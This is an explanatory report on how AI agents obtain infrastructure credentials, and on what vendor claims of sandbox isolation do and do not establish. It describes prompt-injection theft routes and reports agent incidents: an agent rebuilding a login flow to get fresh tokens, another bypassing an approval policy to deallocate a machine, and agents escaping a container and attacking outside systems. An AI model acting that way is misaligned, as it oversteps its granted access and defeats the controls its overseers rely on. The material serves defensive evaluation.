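# How AI vendors substantiate claims that their agents cannot reach infrastructure credentials

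## How an AI agent comes to hold infrastructure credentials

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, often including a command line. Engineering teams use agents to write and test code, diagnose outages, and manage the machines that run their software. Access to those machines requires infrastructure credentials, which are secrets or tokens that let their holder read or change cloud resources or a cluster. A cluster is a group of computers that run software under the control of one system, usually Kubernetes.

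AI agent vendors often say that their product works without access to cluster configuration or cloud credentials. This claim is hard to evaluate without knowing how an agent could get a credential. Often nobody has to give the agent one, because it is already available in the environment where the agent's commands run. Ordinary software is designed to find it there.

### From a question to a command

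When an engineer asks an agent why a service is failing, the question goes first to the harness, the program around the model that sends it input, carries out its tool calls and applies policy. In Anthropic's description of its coding product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the question with its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the resulting text, the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a shell command. The model only produces text, which the harness acts on, so the model itself opens no files or network connections.

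The first tool call for the failing service might be `kubectl get pods`. Kubectl is the command-line client for Kubernetes, and a pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program. The harness starts the command, and kubectl finds a credential on the machine and presents it to the cluster. The cluster returns a list in which one pod keeps restarting. The harness appends that list to the prompt and queries the model again. The next call might fetch the pod's logs, and the one after that might fetch its settings. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of calls.

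In this example, kubectl used a credential that never appeared in the prompt. But the same loop would run `cat ~/.kube/config` in the same way, which prints the file where kubectl keeps its credentials. The secret is then part of the conversation, and the harness sends it again with later requests because each new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool outputs. The secret can also stay on disk. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes every message and tool result to a plaintext file under the user's home directory.

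The agent's commands may run in a sandbox, a restricted environment for code that the agent writes or chooses. A sandbox can be a set of limits on a laptop or a separate machine in a vendor's data centre. It does not necessarily cover every tool. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

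### Where the credentials sit

The simplest infrastructure credential is a cloud access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can find the pair in two environment variables, `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, or in a plain-text file at `~/.aws/credentials`. AWS's tools check a fixed series of places, called the credential provider chain, and use the first valid credential they find. An agent that runs an AWS command therefore acts with whatever key the tools find, and neither the agent nor the engineer has to specify it.

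One place in that chain is the metadata service, a local network address where a cloud machine can fetch facts about itself. On AWS, an administrator can attach a role, a named set of permissions, to a machine. Code on the machine can then send a request to 169.254.169.254 and receive an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. The newer version of the service requires the code to request a separate token first, which adds one line to a shell script. Code can do this without a password as long as it is running on the machine. Other cloud providers commonly use the same address, according to AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*.

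These keys are temporary, and AWS replaces them automatically. AWS documents how to use them from outside the machine by supplying both keys and the session token, so code that can read these credentials can also copy them for use elsewhere until they expire.

A sandbox or agent runs under a cloud identity called its execution role. It can receive the role's keys through a metadata service or environment variables. AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on servers that Amazon manages, uses environment variables, according to MongoDB's development ticket *AWS Auth support for AWS Lambda*.

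The usual credential file for Kubernetes is the kubeconfig, which gives a client a cluster's address and the means to authenticate to it. Vendors often mean this file when they write "cluster configuration". By default kubectl looks for it at `~/.kube/config`, according to Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*, though an environment variable can point to several files, which kubectl then merges. A kubeconfig can list many clusters and many users, with a certificate, token or password for each user. It also records a current context, which is the cluster and user that kubectl uses unless a command specifies otherwise. An engineer who has been working on the production cluster may well leave it as the default for an agent started later.

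Programs inside a cluster get their credential from Kubernetes, which assigns every pod an identity called a service account. Unless someone opts out, Kubernetes also places a token for that account in a file inside the pod, at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`. The cluster's policy determines what the token permits, which may be very little. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* states that current tokens expire and that deleting the pod revokes them. A vendor that runs its hosted agents' sandboxes as pods puts a credential for its own cluster into each one, unless it has turned off this default, so a claim about access to "the cluster" can concern the customer's cluster, the vendor's, or both.

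### What an agent inherits, and what a customer hands over

An agent started from an engineer's terminal begins with all of that engineer's access. Petersen (2026), a consultant who specialises in Kubernetes, describes an example in *Don't let AI Coding agents inherit your trust*. He had asked a coding agent to work out how to repackage some operations scripts. When he checked on its progress, it was running kubectl commands against a production cluster. Nothing broke, and no attacker was involved. The agent was gathering context for its task, and the kubeconfig was available to it.

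An operating system grants permissions to users, and a process that runs as a user has that user's permissions, so it can read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and kubeconfig. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security testers, describes coding agents the same way. Anthropic presents this inheritance as a feature: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

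Default settings do little to narrow the access an agent inherits. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default. Once a user turns it on, its default policy still lets commands read credential files, and it protects only the files and variables that the user lists. A person may not see each command before it runs. In recent versions, an interactive terminal session starts in a mode in which a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex setting that controls which environment variables reach the agent's commands and can filter out those with names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter does not protect credentials stored in files, such as a kubeconfig on disk.

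After the incident, Petersen ran his agents in a stricter sandbox that logged what it blocked. He reports that it regularly blocked actions during routine work, including file scans that drifted towards credential files. His post gives no counts and recommends a particular sandboxing tool, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show that an engineer who knows Kubernetes well had not known what his own agents were trying to access.

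Sazabi openly gives its agent credentials for the customer's cluster. Sazabi's *Kubernetes* requires the full contents of a kubeconfig during setup. Sazabi stores the kubeconfig and "injects it into the sandbox when the agent runs". The stated purpose is to let the agent inspect and manage the cluster, and the sandbox image already includes kubectl. To verify the connection, the customer asks the agent to run a read-only command and checks that it returns real output. This confirms that the credential works inside the sandbox, which a vendor claiming isolation would count as a failure.

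A Sazabi customer knows that the agent's environment holds the key, and can limit the potential damage by choosing a key with few permissions. But an engineer who takes the convenient route and runs the sample command on the same page uploads their entire default kubeconfig, including every cluster and user in the file.

### Why a readable credential matters

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. The attack works because the model receives the engineer's question and the material fetched to answer it in the same prompt, and may treat a planted sentence as part of its task. NVIDIA considers the indirect form, in which the agent picks up the planted text while working, the primary threat to coding agents. The text can be in a repository, a pull request, a project's instruction file for agents, or an external tool's reply. In the failing-service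 example, it could be in the logs, since outsiders can often influence what a public service writes there.

A credential is easier to steal if the agent can read it. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering post about its hosted agent service, describes a first design in which code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection therefore "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and an attacker with those tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered it insufficient to limit the token's permissions, because that depends on a guess about what the model cannot do with a limited token, and such guesses become less reliable as models improve. This is a strong argument against relying on narrow permissions alone, though they still reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen token.

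Even without an attacker, an agent that misreads the logs and holds a key with write permission can restart or delete the wrong thing in production. Claude Code can undo its own file edits, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Read access alone is also a risk. Petersen observes that if a credential enters the conversation during an innocent file scan, a later prompt injection can extract it.

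### Who claims isolation, and what a buyer can see

Several kinds of company now say that their agents avoid this exposure. Cloud providers make this claim about the services in which customers run agents, sandbox vendors about the isolated machines they rent out, makers of operations agents about products that investigate outages, and model companies about the agents they host. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes the claim about the web version of Claude Code, whose sandbox is designed never to contain git credentials or signing keys. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that its redesigned hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, also avoids the exposure, and describes the older arrangement, with the agent "right next to your credentials", as a common choice across the industry.

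A buyer can examine an agent that runs on the buyer's own machine and, in the case of Codex, can also read the harness's source code. A buyer cannot examine a hosted agent this way. By default, Anthropic runs both the harness and the sandbox of Managed Agents on its own infrastructure, and keeps the customer's tokens in a vault it also operates. The customer receives the agent's work and a log of every model call, tool call and result. The log shows what the agent did, but not what else the sandbox would have allowed. Customers can instead run the sandbox in their own cloud account and inspect it, but they then take on more responsibility for securing it. For self-hosted Claude Code sessions, Anthropic makes the customer responsible for isolation, outgoing network traffic and git credentials.

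Watching the agent work would not have revealed the change of design either, because an agent that pushes code to a repository looks much the same whether its token is stored beside it or in a vault elsewhere. The published description can also leave this unclear. Anthropic writes that the tokens are "never reachable from the sandbox", and then that it uses each repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and "wire it into the local git remote". This could mean that the token is stored in the repository's git settings, where any command in the sandbox could print it, or that the git remote points to a proxy that adds the token later, in which case no command could. Anthropic's later account favours the second reading, since it places GitHub tokens in the vault, behind a proxy, but a buyer who had only the first text could not have told which was true.

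## What "no access to credentials" can mean

A vendor that promises "no access to credentials" may mean that it stores no key beside the agent, that the agent cannot obtain a key, that the agent cannot act with one, or that nothing the agent reads contains a secret. A product can have some of these properties and lack others, so nobody can test the promise until the vendor specifies which ones it covers.

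### Four senses of access

An agent possesses a credential if the agent's code can read the credential's value, for example from an environment variable, a file or the memory of a process that the code can inspect. Petersen's coding agent possessed the production kubeconfig from the moment he started the agent, and would have even if it had never run kubectl. An agent also possesses a credential whose value is readable for only two seconds while a tool runs.

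A credential is reachable if its value is not present but the agent's code can obtain it. In Microsoft's sandbox platform, Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, for example, an administrator can attach a managed identity, a cloud identity that needs no stored password, to a group of sandboxes. According to Microsoft's *Identity*, code in such a sandbox finds a local web address and a header value in two environment variables, and receives an access token if it sends a request to that address with that header. InfoQ (2026) describes this as authentication "without embedding credentials in the image or passing secrets through environment variables". That is true of possession, because a search of the sandbox's files and variables would find no token, but it would be false as a claim about reachability, because the code can get a token with one request. By default, every sandbox can get tokens for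 every identity attached to its group. Microsoft lets customers switch this off, and suggests doing so for untrusted code.

Delegated use means that the agent cannot read a credential but can cause actions that the credential authorises. This is the normal result of using a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests. Suppose a broker holds a cluster administrator's token and approves any request addressed to the cluster. If the agent sends a request to delete the cluster, the broker adds the token and the cluster is deleted, even though the vendor's statement that the agent could not read any key is still true.

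Permissions can also be broader than their labels suggest. Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is Microsoft's hosted agent for investigating and fixing outages. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, customers choose between a Reader level, which Microsoft recommends for read-only diagnostics, and a Privileged level. But at either level, the agent's identity also gets a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across the Azure subscription. When the identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask an administrator to approve the action, which then runs with the administrator's permissions. A list of the agent's own roles therefore doesn't cover everything it can do with approval.

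Exposure as data means that a secret reaches the agent inside ordinary content, such as a log, a repository or a command's output. Microsoft gives the example of `az`, Azure's command-line client, which can return a key or connection string in response to a legitimate query. An agent that authenticates every request through a flawless broker might still receive a working database password this way. The claim "credentials never enter the sandbox" would then be true only of the credentials that the tools log in with.

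A single secret can fall under several of these senses over time. A password in a log counts as exposure as data when the agent reads it, and as possession once the agent saves it to a file. The senses are still worth separating because they call for different controls. Deleting a credential file does not block the metadata service, and doing both still leaves passwords in logs.

### "Structurally impossible"

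Microsoft made Azure SRE Agent generally available on 10 March 2026 (dchelupati, 2026, *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release*). By June, Microsoft's security documentation for the product described four components. The model's reasoning runs in a main runtime, while commands and other tools run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A separate service called the identity sidecar manages credentials, and a network proxy handles outgoing requests. Microsoft lists three properties that it says make credential theft "structurally impossible": the sidecar is isolated from where code runs, each token covers only one tool call, and tool processes receive only the environment variables explicitly declared for them.

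The same documentation contains four statements about where credentials go:

- The execution environment never holds credentials directly.
- The sidecar issues a short-lived token to the tool process.
- The proxy attaches tokens to requests, and tool code never handles them directly.
- In private networks, "MSI volume mounts" provide credential access without network traversal. (MSI is an older name for a managed identity.)

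Tool processes run inside the microVM, which is the execution environment. If the sidecar gives a tool process a real token, the environment holds a credential during the call, and other code in the microVM may be able to read it. Limiting a token to one call makes it less useful to an attacker but doesn't prevent its theft. Microsoft says managed identity tokens last about an hour, which is much longer than most tool calls.

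A later Microsoft article, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* (21 August 2026), could reconcile the first three statements. In it, engineering manager Sanchit Mehta explains that a tool receives an opaque single-use handle, which the proxy exchanges for a real credential as the request leaves. If the "token" in the security documentation is this handle, then the tool process receives the handle, the proxy attaches the real token, and the microVM never holds the real token. This is the most plausible reading, but it is an inference, since the security documentation does not mention such handles and the article could describe a newer design.

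It is less clear whether the volume mounts put credentials inside the microVM. Microsoft's sandbox platform can use a managed identity to mount a storage volume without giving that identity's tokens to the code in the sandbox. If the documentation refers to this feature, no credential enters the microVM. But "credential access" more naturally describes a mounted folder from which a program reads a credential, in which case the program would possess the credential. A customer who plans to use the private network option would need to ask Microsoft what the mounted volume contains.

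Microsoft's *Security Overview*, a second account of the same security design, does not include the words "structurally impossible". It says credentials are never stored in the sandbox and are instead injected for each tool call, then discarded. The first account says each tool process starts with its own environment, which other calls cannot see, whereas the *Security Overview* says files and environment persist across calls in the same conversation. A tool that wrote a token to disk would therefore leave it there for the agent's next command. The first account also promises that Microsoft doesn't cache an administrator's credentials once the operation is complete. The *Security Overview* adds that, after an approval, Microsoft stores the administrator's token on the approval record and uses it for the duration of the task. Both statements can be true, but a customer who had read only the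 first account would not know that Microsoft stores the token.

The phrase "structurally impossible" is stronger than the three properties behind it justify. Even on the charitable reading, it covers only the theft of credentials that the agent's tools authenticate with. Mehta is more exact and acknowledges delegated use: "The sandbox can use credentials, but it can't possess them."

### "Never see the real API keys"

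NVIDIA's OpenShell is software for running agents in sandboxes. Its control service, called the gateway, stores the API keys for external services. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, from June 2026, promises that agents never see the real keys. It also says the gateway injects credentials "into the sandbox at provisioning time", meaning when it creates the sandbox. If those are the real keys, the two statements conflict.

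According to NVIDIA's technical documentation, *Providers*, OpenShell puts a worthless placeholder in the agent's environment instead of the real credential. When the agent sends a web request containing the placeholder, a proxy replaces it with the real credential, but only if the operator has tied that credential to the request's destination. NVIDIA had documented this design by April, two months before the promotional text, so the text does not describe an older system. The promotional text apparently uses "credentials" for both the placeholders and the real keys.

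The promotional text limits the promise to "managed inference traffic", meaning requests to an AI model, so it does not cover an agent's GitHub token or cloud key. *Providers* extends the placeholder design to such services, but only where the proxy can process the request as ordinary web traffic. A tool that uses another protocol sends the placeholder itself, which does not work as a credential, and an operator who needs that tool may be tempted to put the real key in by hand.

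The documentation also specifies that it is "the agent process inside the sandbox" that cannot see the keys. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that runs inside every sandbox workload, starts the agent and acts as the local security boundary. The agent process is therefore only one part of what runs there, and a promise about it does not automatically cover the other parts. One vendor's claim about "the sandbox" is considerably stronger than another's claim about "the agent", though the two may sound equivalent.

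An agent can still receive credentials as data. OpenShell's proxy replaces placeholders in outgoing requests but does not alter the content of replies, so if a service returns a password, the agent receives it.

### Two incidents at Microsoft

Mehta reports that the first design of Azure SRE Agent ran the harness, the model's code, the tools and the credentials on one machine. In an early test, the agent was supposed to open a pull request, but its short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, which was on a disk it could access, and found that the harness logged in through OAuth's device-code flow, in which a program displays a code and a person enters it on a website to approve access. The agent rebuilt this flow and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved a new access token to its disk, along with a refresh token that could be used to get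 more.

After the first token expired, neither a search of the machine nor a test of the metadata service and similar addresses would have found a valid GitHub credential, because the new token did not exist until a person approved it. The definition of reachability therefore has to include credentials that the agent can cause someone to issue. Once the agent had saved the tokens, it possessed them, and the refresh token made the problem worse than it had been with the original short-lived token.

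Microsoft moved the harness out of the agent's reach and now issues and renews credentials outside the microVM. Mehta writes that the agent therefore no longer has an opening to rebuild the login when a token expires. This is probably right for the original incident. But the device-code flow is a public standard, so an agent could attempt it without the harness's source code, and the agent still needs access to GitHub for its work. The fix therefore depends on whether the proxy also blocks requests to GitHub's login service, and Mehta does not discuss this.

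In another incident, a customer had committed a credential to a code repository. While investigating a problem, the agent came across this credential and repeated it in its written findings. It also stored a copy in its long-term memory, alongside a reminder not to use it. This was exposure as data. Nobody had given the agent the credential, and no broker could have withheld it, because it was in a file the agent was allowed to read. The exposure became possession when the agent saved the credential to memory, where later sessions could read it. Mehta observes that nobody had listed the investigation summary or the memory store as places to check when replacing the credential.

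A broker does not prevent this kind of incident. Microsoft's answer is to inspect tool output and remove secrets before the output reaches the model, but in August it was testing this only internally. Mehta writes that "Raw secrets never enter the model," though for customers this was still a goal at the time. Mehta also refers to "recognized" secrets, and a filter that recognises keys by their format will miss an unusual password in a log line.

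### A leak outside the sandbox

A flaw in Azure SRE Agent, catalogued as CVE-2026-32173, let outsiders listen in on the hub that streamed messages to and from the agent. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave, discovered the flaw and watched an agent return deployment credentials for live web applications. According to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure's SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*, an outsider needed an Azure account, the predictable web address of the target's agent and about 15 lines of Python. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to improper authentication and rates its severity 8.6 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and the company's advisory lists no known exploitation and requires no action from customers.

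The available dates suggest that the flaw came before the microVM design, or at least before Microsoft documented it. Microsoft reserved the catalogue number on 10 March 2026, the day of the product's general release, and published the entry on 2 April. In December 2025, Microsoft's security documentation for the agent covered only user roles. In May 2026, Microsoft still described a code environment that could not access the network or start other programs, which does not match the later microVM. The "structurally impossible" wording had appeared by June. But documentation often lags behind a product, so these dates do not show when customers' agents moved to the new design.

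It would therefore be unfair to say the flaw refutes the June claim, but the newer design might not have prevented it. The hub delivered agent output containing credentials to people who should not have had it. The eavesdropper never entered a sandbox or stole the agent's own login token. Keeping the agent's own credentials out of the microVM does not close this route if tool results can contain secrets and pass through another part of the service.

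### What a full claim has to establish

The strongest useful version of the claim is that a vendor's agent cannot obtain any infrastructure credential and can use the ones held on its behalf only for specified purposes. The vendor needs six premises to support this version.

1. The list of credentials is complete.
2. None of them is placed in the sandbox.
3. None of them can be fetched from the sandbox.
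4. Delegated use is narrow.
5. The deployed system matches the description.
6. It stays that way.

Vendors can list the credentials they issue, but they do not know which ones customers have left in repositories, logs and configuration files. A list also misses credentials created after it is made, and the token in the GitHub incident did not exist early enough to be listed. Cloud providers' records can supply a reliable list of identities and role assignments, and scanning repositories can find many misplaced secrets, although scanners mostly recognise familiar formats. A claim of no access is much easier to support if the vendor names the credentials it covers. For example, a buyer can check the claim that "the agent cannot obtain the customer's kubeconfig or the keys of its execution role", although it covers less than "no credentials".

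Credentials can also end up in a sandbox by accident, when the software that creates it copies too much from its surroundings. This happened to NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which is built on OpenShell. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24222 Detail* (2026), NemoClaw did not properly restrict the host's environment variables when it created a sandbox, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent read them and send them out. The relevant evidence is a search inside a running sandbox, combined with a review of the settings that create it, because a design diagram would not have revealed the problem. A search made before or after a tool call will miss a token that exists only during the call.

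One objection to the premise that an agent cannot fetch credentials is that nobody can list every route to them. Known routes include metadata services, identity endpoints, shared storage and people who can approve a login. An agent could also break out of the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), published on 25 August, records such an escape in OpenShell for Linux, which affected versions up to 0.0.33 and had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Testers can partly answer the objection by trying to fetch credentials from inside the sandbox, especially if they first confirm that the same attempts succeed with the protection off. For a known route, the configuration can be better evidence than a failed attempt, which might only mean that the tester made a mistake. On Microsoft's sandbox platform, for example, a customer can read the setting that withholds an identity's tokens from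 a sandbox.

Narrow delegated use is difficult for a different reason. An agent that fixes outages needs permission to restart, scale and stop things, and the same command may be routine on one machine and disastrous on another. Mehta describes an agent instructed to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their hardware) after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent matched the situation to an earlier one in its memory and deallocated the machine anyway, by a path that the approval policy did not cover. The agent stole no credentials and used only valid permissions.

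Role assignments and broker policies are good evidence of which actions the agent can cause, and attempting forbidden actions can show whether the limits work. These checks cannot show that the agent will choose well among permitted actions. They can also miss alternative routes to a forbidden action. Microsoft recently found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still available through another. Customers who find the permissions too broad may have only coarse ways to narrow them. In Azure SRE Agent, according to Microsoft's documentation, customers can remove whole resource groups (Azure's containers for related resources) but not individual permissions.

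Published descriptions of the agent's network access conflict, so whether the deployed system matches its description depends partly on which one is used. In August, Mehta wrote that the microVM's outgoing traffic is "default-deny", meaning that a destination is blocked unless someone has allowed it. Microsoft's security documentation describes traffic as limited to known service domains. But according to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, the agent can reach any address on the internet in the default mode. The proxy may check every request and allow them all in that mode, or the texts may concern different versions. The difference matters for any secret that the agent reads. In another incident Mehta describes, an agent that had no tool for reading a screenshot uploaded it to a free public service, and it could have sent a password the same way.

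A customer can test its own agent's network settings, but must rely on someone with more access to inspect the vendor's sidecar, proxy or message hub. An independent tester can examine the live service, an auditor's report can cover the vendor's controls, and hardware attestation, a statement signed by a processor, can identify the software loaded in a protected environment. None of these supports the vendor's claim unless it covers the component the claim is about. For example, examining only the microVM would have missed CVE-2026-32173.

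Even a perfect match can be temporary. Customers can switch Azure SRE Agent's network mode while the agent is running. Mehta describes an external tool server that could expand what it offered without notice after Microsoft had approved it, because the protocol connecting it to the agent could not detect the change. Microsoft has since closed that gap. NVIDIA once presented OpenShell's ban on adding credential providers to a running sandbox as a safeguard, but the newer version in its current documentation lets operators add them.

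New features can also widen what the claim has to cover. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, Azure SRE Agent gained built-in connections to AWS and Google Cloud in November 2026. These connections use temporary identities and require no stored keys, so the credentials the agent holds need not change, but it can now act in two more clouds. The evidence for this last premise has to be continuous or repeated: logs of configuration changes, tests that run again after each release, and a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes.

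### Why absence is harder to support than presence

Sazabi's customers can confirm that its agent has access by having it run a single command. A vendor that claims isolation can't demonstrate it the same way, because a failed command shows only that one route to one credential was closed at the time of the test.

A single example is enough to prove that an agent can obtain credentials, but a claim that it cannot must hold for every combination of credential, route and time. Testers can try only some of these combinations, and the GitHub incident suggests that an agent may find ones they did not think of.

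Failed attempts still count for something, and how much depends on how good the test is. Suppose that a buyer starts with a probability p that the agent has a way to obtain a credential, and runs a test that would find it with probability d. If the test finds nothing, and never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the starting probability of a problem is 30% and a test would catch half of such problems, a clean result lowers the probability to about 18%. A test that would catch nine in ten lowers it to about 4%. A test that could not have found the problem leaves it at 30%, no matter how often the tester repeats the test. These numbers are illustrative, since buyers rarely know what share of problems a test would catch. When they don't know, a clean result could justify any of these conclusions.

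The full claim is also harder to support because it is true only if all six premises are. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. In practice they are not independent, because how careful a vendor is will likely affect several of them at once. Even so, strong evidence for one premise cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another.

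A vendor can make a claim of absence easier to verify by reducing what has to be checked. If all traffic from the sandbox must pass through one proxy, and real credentials exist only on the far side of it, an examiner can concentrate on the proxy and the sandbox's boundary instead of guessing every command an agent might run. This is the best argument for designs like those of Microsoft and NVIDIA, and it is what "structurally impossible" would mean if the phrase were accurate. The argument covers only the credentials that the design keeps behind the proxy, so it does not cover a password in a log, which passes through the proxy as permitted content.

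## What a sandbox does and does not keep away from an agent

A sandbox separates the agent's code from what lies outside it, but does not protect credentials placed inside. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that agent-written code can use "the files, credentials, and network available to its environment". A vendor that responds to a question about credentials by naming its sandbox technology has therefore answered only part of the question.

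### Four kinds of boundary

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. Programs request this access through system calls.

The lightest kind of sandbox applies operating-system rules to one process and the programs it starts. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes one such tool, sandbox-runtime, which limits the paths and network domains a process can use. The host's kubeconfig is still on the same disk, so the process can read it if the rules don block this or if an attacker exploits a flaw in the kernel. Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't block this by default.

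A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. The program can't read the host's kubeconfig unless someone mounts that file or its directory, making it visible inside the container. But the container still uses the host's kernel, so code can escape through a kernel flaw. Code can also escape if a setting gives the container extra privileges.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. After taking over a package server, they used a recently published Linux flaw to escape its container and gain full control of the host machine. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "Containers don't contain". This is too sweeping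 as a general rule, but it is a fair warning to a vendor that runs capable agents on a shared kernel, since a single unpatched machine allowed the agents to escape the container.

gVisor is a program that stands between a container and the host's kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. To reach a credential on the host, an attacker would have to exploit gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. The cost is speed. Anthropic estimates that simple system calls take about twice as long and that work which opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower, though pure computation is almost unaffected. Pluto Security reports that Claude Managed Agents uses gVisor, and that the agent's code runs as the administrator inside the container, without the kernel's own system-call filter. Pluto considers this a deliberate choice, because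 gVisor makes the filter redundant, but it leaves a great deal resting on gVisor.

A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. An attacker who exploits that kernel controls only the microVM, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the code that imitates hardware for them to get further. Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, which makes it practical to run one for each session. MicroVMs usually rank above gVisor, but Anthropic gives both its top rating, "with correct setup", and warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure. After the July incident, OpenAI required microVMs for every workload in the affected research environment.

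### Isolation strength and credential placement

Stronger isolation makes it harder for an agent to reach anything outside its sandbox, but it doesn't protect credentials placed inside. If a microVM has a cloud key in an environment variable, the agent can print the key without attacking the microVM, so the vendor's claim of no access is false. Even a plain container may satisfy the claim if it contains no credentials and runs on a host that holds none and has no route to any, because an attacker who escaped the container would still find no key on that host.

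Docker's product for running coding agents keeps some credentials away from the agent but can expose others. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each agent gets its own microVM, and a proxy on the host adds the model provider's API key to requests, so the key never enters the microVM unless the user puts it there. But the standard command for starting a sandbox shares the developer's current directory with it. Developers often keep passwords and API keys there in a `.env` file, which the agent can read.

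Docker offers a stricter "clone mode", in which the agent edits a private copy of the repository and the original is mounted read-only. Docker warns that the agent can still read the original's files, including `.env`. The same page lists credentials in the repository's `.git/config` among the things that "stay on the host". This seems to mean only that the agent's copy has its own configuration, because the read-only mount covers every file under the repository's root. If so, the agent could read a token saved in the original's `.git/config`.

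Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent by default. An SSH agent is a small program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds login keys and uses them on request. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the microVM can use the program to log in or sign something. This delegated use extends to every server that those keys open and the sandbox's network rules allow.

Experimental evidence suggests that even imperfect sandboxes stop the simplest thefts. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-source personal agents, each on a virtual machine that they reset before every test. Two of their 16 attacks targeted secrets in environment variables and credentials in the places where programs store them. Both worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and failed on the other three agents, although the researchers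 had to switch on the sandbox for one of them, Nanobot. Small mistakes still undid other protections in two sandboxed agents, allowing the researchers to change IronClaw's configuration and extract the hidden instructions of NVIDIA's NemoClaw.

The study counted an attack as failed after three unsuccessful trials and did not try chains of attacks, so these failures are weak evidence that a determined attacker would also fail. NemoClaw resisted the environment-variable test, but a flaw in the same product let the host's environment variables into the sandbox.

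### Moving the harness out

The harness needs credentials too, at least for the model and often for the customer's systems. In every set-up that Anthropic's deployment guide describes, Claude Code runs inside the boundary with the commands it starts, so a key given directly to the harness is in the same environment as the agent's code. The operator can avoid this by using a credential broker or running the harness outside the boundary.

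Claude Managed Agents runs the harness outside the sandbox. Anthropic's harness calls the sandbox as it would any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. If the sandbox crashes, the harness receives an error and can start a new sandbox. Code in the sandbox has no harness files to search and no harness process to inspect. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same separation, with the harness handling authentication, approvals and audit logs while the sandbox runs commands. OpenAI describes running both together as convenient for prototypes.

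If the sandbox can read the harness's disk, the two are not separate, even if the vendor's diagram shows them that way. The agent's code can search the harness's configuration, logs and saved tokens. Even source code can be enough, as the Azure SRE Agent incident showed.

Sharing a process space creates a similar problem. An operating system may let one program inspect the memory or environment variables of another running under the same user, and the harness must keep its keys in one of those places while using them. Linux also presents environment variables as files, so a flaw that let OpenAI's agents only read files on a Hugging Face machine was enough to expose a production credential.

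A sandbox can still receive credentials when the harness runs outside it. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer pass environment variables and storage credentials to each new sandbox, and a harness can deliver a cloud key this way even from a separate data centre. Saving the sandbox's state for later use can also save the key, so OpenAI advises marking sensitive values as temporary.

Files that leave the sandbox are another risk. An agent can change a build script or project setting that the developer's tools later run on the host, with the developer's own credentials. The agent's code then runs outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox worked as intended. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. Docker advises developers to review such files as they would a contribution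 from a stranger.

### The settings that matter in a cluster

When a vendor runs sandboxes as Kubernetes pods, a few settings determine which credentials the agent's code can get. Microsoft says a single compromised AI pod can expose cluster tokens, credentials for the systems that build and deploy software, and access to Azure through a managed identity; no single setting removes all three.

| Setting | What it removes | What remains if the vendor misses it |
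|---|---|---|
| No service account token | The pod's credential for the cluster | The agent's code can do whatever the account permits |
| No host paths | Direct access to files on the host | The code can read any credential stored under the shared path |
| No container socket | Access to the program that controls the host's containers | The code can gain full control of the host |
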